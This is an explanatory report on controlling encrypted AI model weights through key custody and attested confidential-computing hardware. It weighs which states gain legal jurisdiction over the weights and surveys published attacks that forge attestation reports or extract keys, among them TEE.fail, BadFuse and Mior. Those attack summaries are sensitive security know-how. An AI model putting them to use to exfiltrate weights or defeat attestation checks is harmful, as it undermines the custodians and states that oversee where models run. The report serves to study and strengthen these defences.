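# Key custody and attested hardware as a basis for jurisdiction over AI model weights

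## Model weights, encryption keys and the meaning of jurisdiction

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware and a readable copy of the weights can run or alter the model. A developer can encrypt the weights, store the encrypted file on a machine in one country and keep the key in another. Key custody means holding that key or controlling its use. Before releasing the key, the custodian can require the receiving hardware to pass remote attestation, in which a machine provides a signed report of what it is and what software it has loaded.

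States have mostly governed computers through their control of the territory the computers are in. A server in Frankfurt comes under German law, and German police can walk in and unplug it. Plans for controlling AI often rely on physical location too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, proposes keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that outsiders have some hope of monitoring its use. Key custody might let a state control weights, and the training runs that produce them, on machines its police cannot reach. Whether that control works and whether it amounts to legal authority are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

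### Why a copy is as good as the original

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. In each layer, the hardware multiplies the numbers by weights and adds up the results. Training is the long process of adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. A California statute enacted in September 2025, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The statute also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by their own staff or by outsiders.

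An exact copy of a model's weights behaves just as the first file does, and the owner may never notice that the copy exists. Copying is attractive because whoever takes the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). According to RAND, the taker also needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly.

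The computing power deserves more weight than it got in 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls for frontier AI, notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on sixty-four or more accelerators, which are specialised chips. Anyone may download the file, but far fewer people have the hardware to run the model at full size.

### A terabyte and thirty-two bytes

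A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored as one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each, also a common choice. Sending the smaller file over a gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a quarter hours. RAND treated this size as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice and block.

A modern 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, so the file is about 31 billion times the size of its key. The key fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters. Guessing it is impractical because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A machine that tried 10²⁴ of them every second would need around 10⁵³ seconds to try them all, and only roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

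If model weights are encrypted, a custodian can guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of data and all its copies. The custodian can keep the key inside a single tamper-resistant device, move it across a border instantly, or refuse to let anyone use it. Destroying the only copy of the key immediately makes every encrypted copy of the weights useless, including copies that nobody knew about.

A key's small size is also a weakness. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with the research ideas behind them. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can put on a few secured servers, whereas a good idea is compact enough to escape in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. The paper is not about keys, but a key is more compact than almost any idea. It is easier to guard than the weights because it can be kept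 in one place and almost nobody needs to see it, but if it does get out, the leak will be too small for its size to raise an alarm.

The key controls only encrypted copies of the weights, and no custodian can change that. Withholding the key has no effect on a readable master copy that the developer keeps at home, or on a copy that someone made after a server decrypted the weights.

### What encryption protects, and when

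Engineers distinguish three states of data. Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a thief who steals the disk or an official who seizes it gets only unreadable data. Encryption in transit protects data moving over a network from anyone tapping the line. Most computer systems have had both for years.

The third state, data in use, is the hard one to protect. An ordinary processor needs the actual number to multiply by a weight, so the server has to decrypt the weights into its memory before the model can produce a word. From then on, anyone with full control of the machine may be able to read them. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for spreading AI workloads across many owners' machines, gives the example of hospital records. Keeping the records on the hospital's own processor reduces their exposure, but the hospital's administrators may still see them unencrypted. An encrypted connection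 to someone else's machine does not make the processing there confidential.

Key custody gives very little lasting control unless the key and weights are also protected while in use. If the custodian sends the key to a server abroad without that protection, the server's owner can copy the key, the weights or both, and the custodian loses control after the first use. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the workload in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner while they are in use. The claims below about control from a distance assume that this isolation holds.

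### Jurisdiction to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three powers that a state may hold separately. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and drafts international law, set them out in an annex to its 2006 report. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to decide the rights of parties to a case. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to make people comply, if necessary by force. These powers have different limits because passing a law about something abroad intrudes much less on another state than sending officers there.

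A state needs some link to whatever it wants to regulate. Four links matter most here:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what is on its soil and what happens there. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by American jurists, includes interests in things present within the territory.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its nationals abroad, companies included.
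- **Effects.** A state may regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory.
- **Protection of the state.** A state may regulate foreign conduct that threatens its fundamental interests, above all its security.

States' claims to jurisdiction often overlap. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurers in Britain because their conduct had affected the American market, although British law already regulated them. There is no settled way to rank such claims. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, agrees with the Restatement's American drafters that customary international law does not oblige courts to weigh one state's interest against another's, but he thinks broader principles, such as non-intervention, should still restrain them. Scholars also disagree about whether international law limits which civil cases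 a court may hear. Two states can therefore give one company contradictory orders, each on an accepted basis.

The rules on enforcement are stricter, and the usual starting point is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that Turkey needed a positive rule of international law entitling it to try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927. It reasoned that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty permits it, but that on its own territory a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to events elsewhere.

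People use the name "Lotus principle" for either half. The second half has always been less secure, because the judges split six to six, as *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records, and the President's casting vote decided the case. The first half matters more for encrypted weights and remains the governing rule. According to the United Nations annex, a state may not investigate crimes or arrest suspects on another state's territory without that state's consent. The annex lists breaches, including an American search of data on Russian territory, which US officials justified by saying the data would otherwise have been lost.

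### One model, four states

An example illustrates these distinctions. A developer in state A has trained a model and keeps a readable master copy there. It has placed an encrypted copy on a server in state B, the host state. A separate company in state C holds the key to that copy and releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. A chip maker in state D designed the server's processors and vouches for their identity. The table shows what each state can do about the copy in B if the hardware works as designed.

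| State | Stop it running? | Run it? | Inspect it? | Order someone else to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Only through the developer | Not this copy without the key, though the developer can run the master copy | Yes, through the master copy | The developer, including its conduct abroad |
| B, server | Yes, by cutting the power or seizing the machine | Not without the key | It can see traffic and power use, but not the weights | The data centre's operator and anyone else on its soil |
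| C, key | Yes, from the next time the server needs the key | Not without the encrypted file and enough accelerators | Not without the encrypted file | The key holder |
| D, chips | Only through the chip maker, and seldom at once | No | No | The chip maker, including its conduct abroad |

Running the copy requires the encrypted file, the key and working hardware, and no state in the table has all three. Losing any one of them is enough to stop it. Custody of the key therefore gives state C something like a veto, though a slightly delayed one, because a server that already has the weights in memory can keep running until it restarts, unless its software requires it to retrieve the key again at intervals. State B also has a veto, and a faster one, but seizing the machine would not let B use the model inside, as seizure usually would. If B and C cooperate, they can run the model against the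 wishes of both the developer and state A.

The last column of the table depends on whether State C can compel a company to use or withhold the key. The company must have staff and assets within reach of State C's courts, but State C need not own the key or even see it. One route to such an order is the legal test of possession, custody or control, which requires a person to produce what they can obtain, wherever it is stored.

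State C is also the newest of the four. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that sorts sovereignty over computing into three levels: the territory where the machines are located, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the company that sells the accelerators. These correspond fairly closely to states B, A and D, but none corresponds to C, the key holder's state. *DICOMPUTE* does list key custody, along with software updates and remote login services, among the foreign dependencies that can undermine a "sovereign" system on local hardware.

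### Practical power and legal authority

One claim about key custody is that it gives the custodian practical power over model weights. This claim is empirical, and it is false if the server's owner can read the weights while they are in use, if other readable copies exist, or if the custodian yields to pressure from someone else.

The other claim is that key custody gives, or ought to give, legal authority. Proving the first claim does not prove this one. A ransomware gang that encrypts a hospital's files has complete practical power over them but no jurisdiction. Legal authority can also exist without practical power. The United Nations annex cites courts including Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in a case about Holocaust denial on the internet, for the view that a state can make law and decide cases even where it cannot enforce the result.

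State C starts with a legal advantage. Sending agents to switch off the server in B would plainly break the rule in *Lotus*, and wiping it remotely would also be hard to defend. Ordering a domestic company to withhold a key looks different because the officials, the company and the key are all in C, and only the consequence falls in B. Turkey was in a similar position in 1926, when it had no power over a French officer at sea but gained it once his ship docked.

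Even if C acts only within its own territory, it must also show that it may regulate what happens on a server in B, because the annex treats a valid power to make a rule as a precondition for enforcing it. C's territorial link to that server is a 32-byte key, which may be too weak. Ryngaert raises a comparable doubt about the United States, which has claimed authority over foreign transactions because the dollars passed through American bank accounts; he thinks some territorial links are too thin to count. The American drafters' current test, a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, leaves room for new kinds of link if enough states come to accept them as law, and custody of a key could become one. At present C would do better to rely on nationality, effects or its own security. Where one of those applies, the key gives C a way to enforce authority it already has.

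The argument for going further, and giving authority over the model to the state where the key is held, is that a rule has little value unless the state that makes it can enforce it, and C can stop the model without B's help. But a key is much easier to move than a data centre. A developer that disliked C's rules could transfer custody to another country in an afternoon, and the law governing the model would change even though the weights, the server and everyone affected by them stayed where they were.

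## How attested hardware decides where encrypted weights can run

State C's veto over the copy in state B works only if a key service in C can verify what a remote machine is and what software it is running. The custodian may distrust the machine's owner, so it can't rely much on the owner's word. Attested key release therefore uses remote attestation and sends the key only to a machine that passes.

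For now, the weights have to be decrypted somewhere before a model can run. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on numbers while they stay encrypted, could in principle avoid this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes these methods as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

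### From encrypted file to running model

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, named the parties to such an exchange in RFC 9334 (2023). The attester is the machine that has to prove itself. The verifier checks the proof. The relying party, here the key service, acts on the verifier's result. One organisation can run both the verifier and the key service.

The developer usually encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key that stays inside the key service. The encrypted data key can be stored beside the file, because only the service can decrypt it. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, access now depends on permission under the service's policy, not on knowing a secret. AES-GCM, a common cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as a single message, so a one-terabyte model must be split into at least fifteen messages.

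The operator in state B downloads the encrypted file and starts a TEE, which may be a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an encryption engine in the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. At this stage the TEE contains a loading program and no secrets. Anyone can reverse-engineer that program, so the developer cannot hide a key in it.

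As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash that serves as a fingerprint of the software it loads. SHA-384, a common hash function, turns a program of any size into 48 bytes, and changing one character of the program gives a completely different result. The chip puts the measurement into a report, along with the versions of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip itself. The chip then signs the report with a private key that traces back to the root of trust, usually a key that the chip maker fixed in the hardware.

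The report also contains a random number that the key service has just sent, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. It includes a public key that the TEE has just created, and the matching private key never leaves the TEE.

The verifier now checks that the report's signature leads back to a real chip maker, that the maker has not revoked the chip's certificate and that the firmware is recent enough. It also checks the random number and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a blueprint from the leading designer of AI chips, divides this work among several services. The machine sends its evidence to a key broker. The broker forwards it to an attestation service, which gets the approved values from a third service. For specialised hardware, the attestation service can pass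 the check on to NVIDIA's or Intel's online service. Where it does, the chip maker takes part whenever a machine asks for a key, so a refusal in state D would block the next key release.

In RFC 9334's background-check model, the relying party consults the verifier. In its passport model, the machine first gets a signed result from the verifier, then shows it to relying parties. NVIDIA's design combines elements of both, since a machine that passes the check receives a token and uses it to request the key. The choice of model affects how quickly a custodian can withdraw approval, because a token remains valid until it expires unless the key service checks again.

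If the verifier accepts the report, the key service applies the rest of its policy, which can include conditions unrelated to the chip, such as whether the customer has paid. It then unlocks the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the report and sends it. The owner's network carries the message, but only the TEE that produced the report can open it. Inside the TEE, the loading program decrypts the weights, and the model can start answering questions.

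### Why the CPU's word is not enough

A large model does most of its arithmetic on accelerators, usually GPUs, which are separate from the machine's main processor, the CPU. A report from the CPU proves nothing by itself about the GPU. If the GPU's debugging features are switched on, the owner may be able to read the weights from the GPU's memory, even if the CPU's memory is well protected. The key service therefore needs reports from both, and evidence that the two reports belong to the same start-up of the same machine.

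Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to bring the GPU inside the protected area. In one, the key goes straight to a TEE on the GPU, and the CPU only forwards data it cannot read. In another, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to a TEE on the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has the features these designs require. The CPU's TEE can also connect to an accelerator without such features, but the weights then travel to it unencrypted, and the two companies say this approach is "not airtight".

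Their paper treats the accelerator as a single device and excludes the links between accelerators from its scope. This is a big omission for frontier models, because a model spread over dozens of accelerators, such as Kimi K3, must constantly pass intermediate results between them. Its custodian would need evidence about every accelerator and protection on every link.

This encryption slows the model somewhat. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues ran language models on NVIDIA's H100 with the protection on and off. The slowdown was under 7 per cent for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, while the arithmetic inside the GPU ran at almost full speed. A small slowdown makes sense for a model in use, since the weights cross that connection only once, when the model loads, and a question and its answer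 usually come to a few kilobytes. The test covered one generation of chip and models much smaller than today's largest. The 7 per cent figure probably does not apply to training, which moves far more data between chips than answering questions does.

### Who has to trust whom

The commercial case for this design is a company that wants to run someone else's proprietary model on its own machines, as Google already allows with Gemini. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls, what the others rely on it for and what it should never obtain. The main entries are these:

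| Party | Controls | Others rely on it to | Should not obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the software inside the TEE and the rules for releasing the key | Define the approved software | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Who may use the service, what data go in and what the logs keep | Decide what data may enter | Readable weights or keys |
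| Platform operator | The physical machine, its firmware, network and storage | Keep the service available and start it correctly | Readable weights, keys or TEE memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | The start-up, measurement and attestation tools | Make those tools work correctly | Live model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | The approved values, the release policy and the key store | Apply the policy correctly and keep an audit trail | Control of the host machine, by default |

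States do not appear in this table, but they can replace or direct the parties that do. State B can take the platform operator's place, by court order or by force. NVIDIA says that confidential computing does not protect against an operator that cuts the power, blocks the network or refuses to start the TEE. State C can give orders to the key-release authority. The arrangement works only if that authority is honest and competent. If someone corrupts or impersonates its administrator, the key can go to the wrong machine, and the hardware will still protect it there.

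NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through things such as timing or power use. This is reasonable for an ordinary business customer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make an attack by the machine's owner not "economically or logically viable". A hospital that rents out spare servers has little reason to spend millions on opening up a chip. A host state that wants a frontier model might spend that much, and it can keep the machine in a laboratory for as long as it likes. The threat model therefore leaves out the attacker that matters most in a dispute between states, and published cases of broken attestation show that physical access is a real weakness.

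The software inside the TEE must be trusted separately, because a measurement shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. If the approved program contains a function that exports the weights, the TEE will run that function. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the serving code for its Model Vault product so that outside auditors can check that the code does not log, export or leak data.

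Publishing the source code is not enough on its own, because whoever compiles it could secretly add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic favour a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source separately and checks that the results are identical. This ought to appeal to states that distrust each other, since A and B could each build the program at home and compare 48-byte hashes without letting in the other's inspectors.

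### Where the key service sits

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service, and each one puts the power to withhold the key in different hands.

The most convenient way to hold the key is to use a ready-made key service from the cloud company that also hosts the model. The developer writes the policy for releasing the key, but the cloud company runs the computers that enforce it and could technically get around it. Anyone who took over the developer's administrator account could also rewrite the policy and decrypt the weights. Because the same company hosts the model and holds the key, a single court order to that company could reach everything needed to run the model.

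The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, perhaps in another country. This arrangement gives state C its veto. It is harder to build because the developer has to protect the keys, secure a connection across the internet and check attestation reports correctly, and a mistake in any of these could expose the weights.

The key service can also run inside the same TEE as the model, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights defines five security levels, the top two of which are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber institutions to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that those two levels effectively require this option. But if the key exists only inside a machine in B, a custodian in C cannot withhold it, so the design that best prevents theft also removes the foreign veto. A state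 that wants both the theft protection and the veto would have to make the TEE obtain separate permission from abroad before running.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an approved machine needs to decrypt the weights. They also recommend logging every decryption. Such a log would help a state that oversees a custodian, since it would record each time a machine abroad obtained the key.

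### The Weight Custody Manifest

Until recently, each developer had to write its own release rules for its own key service. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an early version of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for these rules. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, writes that there is demand for the format because customers increasingly want frontier models on infrastructure they control, including sovereign clouds, and the developer has only a contract to rely on once the weights leave its data centre.

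The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE writes in the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the model's builder and its custodian both sign the manifest, which lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence that the machine must supply. The key broker then runs the exchange described above.

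Requiring two signatures could be useful when the builder is in state A and the custodian in state C. If the broker accepts only policies that both companies have signed, neither can approve new software without the other. However, signatures alone do not give a policy authority. Siddique notes that the broker must already have a particular manifest on record, since otherwise a machine could present any validly signed policy. Whoever configures the broker therefore makes the final decision about which policy it accepts.

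OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. According to Pogorelec, the public version runs the broker and the model's side of the exchange in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. All 91 checks in the public test suite passed, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the rules work as written, but a developer still has to test the real machine it plans to run the model on.

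OPAQUE acknowledges that if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, the broker cannot tell a forged report from a real one, because the forgery carries a valid signature. A better manifest would not fix this, since every check in it assumes that only the chip can sign.

### A sample policy, clause by clause

Suppose the custodian in state C writes this policy for the copy in state B:

> Release the key only to a machine that runs version 4.2 of our serving program, with CPU and GPU firmware no older than the versions we approved in November 2026 and with debugging off. Release nothing after 30 June 2027, and require each machine to renew its permission every 24 hours. The operator must be Company N, and the machine must be in state B. Company N may use the model only for civilian medical research.

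Only part of this policy is something a chip can vouch for.

| Clause | What attestation can prove | What the custodian still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software | The measurement matches version 4.2 | Version 4.2 is safe and does not leak the weights |
| Approved firmware | The chip reports an approved version with debugging off | The approved version has no serious flaw |
| Expiry date | Nothing is needed for new releases, because the key service uses its own clock | A machine that already has the key will stop on time |
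| Permitted operator | The request comes from a particular chip | Company N still owns and controls that chip |
| Location | Nothing directly | The machine is in state B |
| Purpose | An approved filter or logging program is running | The users are doing civilian medical research |

The custodian can narrow some of these gaps. For the operator clause, it can keep a list of the chips that Company N bought and refuse requests from any others. A match shows that Company N bought the chip, but the company may since have sold it, rented it out or lost it to a government seizure. The TEE can also require a password or certificate that only Company N should have, although someone else could have obtained it.

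The custodian can check a machine's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of whoever sent the question. That area can cross national borders. Around Frankfurt, for example, it includes Luxembourg and parts of France and Belgium. The method also needs a trustworthy questioner near the machine, and it assumes that the chip itself sent the reply.

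A chip is even less able to measure a user's purpose. A custodian can require a filter that refuses certain requests and prove that the filter is running. But the filter processes only text, and a hospital and a weapons programme could ask the same question about how a virus spreads.

Laws and contracts usually restrict who has a model, where it is and what they do with it, and attestation is worst at enforcing those restrictions. A regulator in C that banned supply to a particular company could use attested hardware to ensure that only certain chips ran the model. But it would need delivery records, inspections and honest intermediaries to find out whose chips they were, as export officials do now.

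### Taking the key back

The custodian can have the key service refuse new releases at any time. This does not recall weights that a TEE has already decrypted, so C's veto is delayed.

A short-term permission can limit the delay. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a machine has to renew its authorisation on a schedule, and if the authorisation lapses, the protected software must stop serving the model and wipe its key. This also covers a host that cuts the network cable to avoid a shutdown order, because the software stops if it receives no renewal from the key service. Attestation makes the design more credible because the custodian can check, before releasing the key, that the TEE is running a program that contains the rule.

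A shorter renewal interval gives C stronger control, but it also makes B depend more on C's key service staying online, which B may reasonably dislike. With the 24-hour renewal in the sample policy, a machine that renewed a minute before C withdrew permission could keep running for almost another day. Ten-minute renewals would cut that delay to at most ten minutes, but a short network fault between B and C could then shut down a hospital's system in B.

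The stopping rule also has to work inside the machine. Agentic AI Foundation notes that the protected software needs a suitable source of time, since a machine with a slow clock would keep running after its permission expired. The article also warns that a program's record of wiping a key does not prove that the key is gone from memory. The software also has to clear the decrypted weights from memory, because wiping the key does not remove them.

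When a developer retires a version of the protected program, it must also remove that version from the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a version retired because of a security flaw stays on the list, an attacker can run it, still pass attestation, and use the flaw to get at the weights.

A renewal schedule has no effect on readable copies of the weights outside the TEE, such as the developer's master copy or, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, an insecure backup. A developer could avoid this by destroying its readable copy after encrypting the weights or by training the model inside a TEE, but the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper does not cover how to design confidential training. Encrypted copies are also a risk, because a thief can store one for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

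The model's answers also leave the TEE, and a customer can collect enough of them to train a second model to imitate the first, a process called distillation. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft technical specification that uses the vocabulary of RFC 9334, proposes extra controls on information that a model's operator wants to restrict more tightly than ordinary answers. These controls would complement attestation and confidential computing, which protect the weights but don't stop answers from leaving the TEE.

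### Weights that need no key

Key custody cannot control where a model runs once its weights are public. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. The developer has no key to withhold and cannot recall the copies. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions of such models on consumer hardware.

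In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If C withholds the key to a closed model and this gap stays as it is, a user in B with enough accelerators can expect to download something about as capable within months. That delay may still matter a great deal, for example if the model is unusually good at finding security flaws and defenders need time to fix them. Withholding a key is much less useful for keeping a given level of ability away from a country permanently.

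Gomes thinks restricting open weights would mostly push their use out of sight, and prefers to govern them through hardware. One measure he lists is a limit on how much computing a chip will do for software that has not passed attestation. This limit would apply to downloaded models as well as encrypted ones, but whoever controls the chips would set it, with no role for a custodian of model keys.

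## Known failures of attestation

Attested key release depends on the assumption that only a genuine chip can sign a valid report. Since 2018, researchers have forged such reports several times. They have also extracted secrets from machines whose reports were accurate.

### Exposed machines and false machines

Some flaws let an operator read or alter what is inside a real TEE, so the key to the weights can leak even when the custodian sends it to the right machine. The theft of a chip's attestation key does wider damage, because anyone who has a copy of it can sign a report describing any software on any computer, even one with no TEE. A custodian that accepts the report sends the key to the weights to a machine whose owner can copy anything sent to it.

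When one machine at a cloud company is exposed, the loss is usually limited to the customer data on that machine. But if the machine holds a model's weights, a single leak gives away the whole model. A stolen attestation key does more damage, because the thief can keep using it to collect new models until someone notices and revokes the key.

Most published cases concern three products. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. In the table, "software" means the attacker controls the server's system software or firmware but never opens the server. "Physical" means the attacker handles the hardware, usually while controlling the software too.

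| Case | Products | Access | Published equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Intel SGX | Software | None | Stolen attestation keys |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Mostly physical | About $10 | Exposed memory, false attestation |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | About $50 | Exposed memory, false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical | About $1,000 | Stolen attestation key |
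| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys on Intel, exposed program keys on AMD |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on one processor generation | Software | None | Stolen root secret, forged reports for any firmware version |
| Mior, September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | None | Exposed and altered memory, forged reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | "Low-cost" | Old data accepted as new, forged reports on TDX |
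| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | None | Exposed data |

### From Foreshadow to TEE.fail

Two teams found Foreshadow independently, one at KU Leuven in Belgium and the other with members from the Technion, the University of Michigan and the University of Adelaide. SGX reports were anonymous at the time, so a verifier could tell that a genuine Intel chip had signed a report but not which one. A single stolen key therefore cast doubt on every SGX machine. Intel updated its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and issued new attestation keys so that verifiers could reject machines without the update.

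Researchers at KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham developed BadRAM. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory when a server starts. Less than a year later, an overlapping team built Battering RAM, which got past that check, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap at about the same time. The Intel machines in these two attacks were third-generation Xeons with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Customers could still hope that newer servers were safe.

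Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extended the WireTap work to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. They spent under $1,000 by using second-hand parts, and they argue that a hobbyist could do the same. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. A host that already runs the server could easily meet both conditions.

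Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated "UpToDate", so a custodian that insisted on the latest firmware would have accepted the machine. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted the signing keys of a program inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes that virtual machine but does not let another one impersonate it.

Intel told the team that microcode cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, and its notice kept such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of the attack outside research.

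Part of the weakness came from a deliberate decision to give up some memory protection for greater capacity. According to Chuang and colleagues, the SGX design for personal computers could detect memory tampering and the reuse of old data, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. The server design covers up to a terabyte but lacks both protections. The 512-megabyte limit would be far too small for frontier weights.

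### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

TEE.fail also affected GPUs, where the weights are held most of the time. NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs requires a TEE on the CPU. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, along with a forged CPU report. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads, including the front end of a language model, with no TEE protection.

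The attackers used a genuine GPU report that described another machine, so they did not need to steal a key from the GPU. In this design, the software in the CPU's TEE supplies the evidence that both reports come from the same machine. If the CPU report is forged, that evidence is forged too. A custodian that relies on the GPU maker's reputation is therefore also relying on the CPU maker, Intel or AMD, and a better-protected GPU would not have prevented this attack.

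### What 2026 added

After TEE.fail, a custodian could at least tell itself that the attacker had to open the server. Several findings in 2026 needed software alone.

Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted a root secret stored in EPYC Milan chips, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed these chips so that nobody could pass off old, flawed firmware as new. It numbers the versions of each firmware layer from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip derives the secret for version *v* by applying a hash function 255 − *v* times to the root secret. Hashing can't be reversed, so someone who breaks version 3 can calculate the secrets for versions 2, 1 and 0 but not for version 4. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the secrets for all versions, so this result, which Shen and Qin call BadFuse, allows a forger to claim any firmware version, including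 ones that fix the flaw.

AMD did not think this called for action. It told the researchers that BadFuse depends on their earlier attack, MilanLaunchy, which uses an already disclosed flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes that attack as a legacy problem, mitigated in 2021 and impossible on modern firmware. This is a fair answer for a customer whose operator is honest, but the operator decides which firmware a server runs, and once the root secret is out, a distant custodian can no longer tell from the report whether the machine has the fix. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, cites the case as an example of the risk in trusting a single anchor, while noting that AMD patched the initial flaw. The primer also points to the crude remedy of refusing all Milan chips, which a custodian can recognise because AMD certifies each processor family under a separate key.

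*Mior* (2026) is harder for AMD to dismiss because the attacker is a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines), which SEV-SNP is mainly meant to resist. The hypervisor could read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* reports a narrower failure, in which privileged software recovers data from protected virtual machines, and AMD assigned it a vulnerability number. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026) covered both, but only Mior lets an attacker forge reports.

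Physical attacks also got easier. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact device that an attacker can install in minutes. Current server TEEs can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date, and the device exploits this to make a protected machine accept old data as new. The team also forged attestation reports on Intel's TDX.

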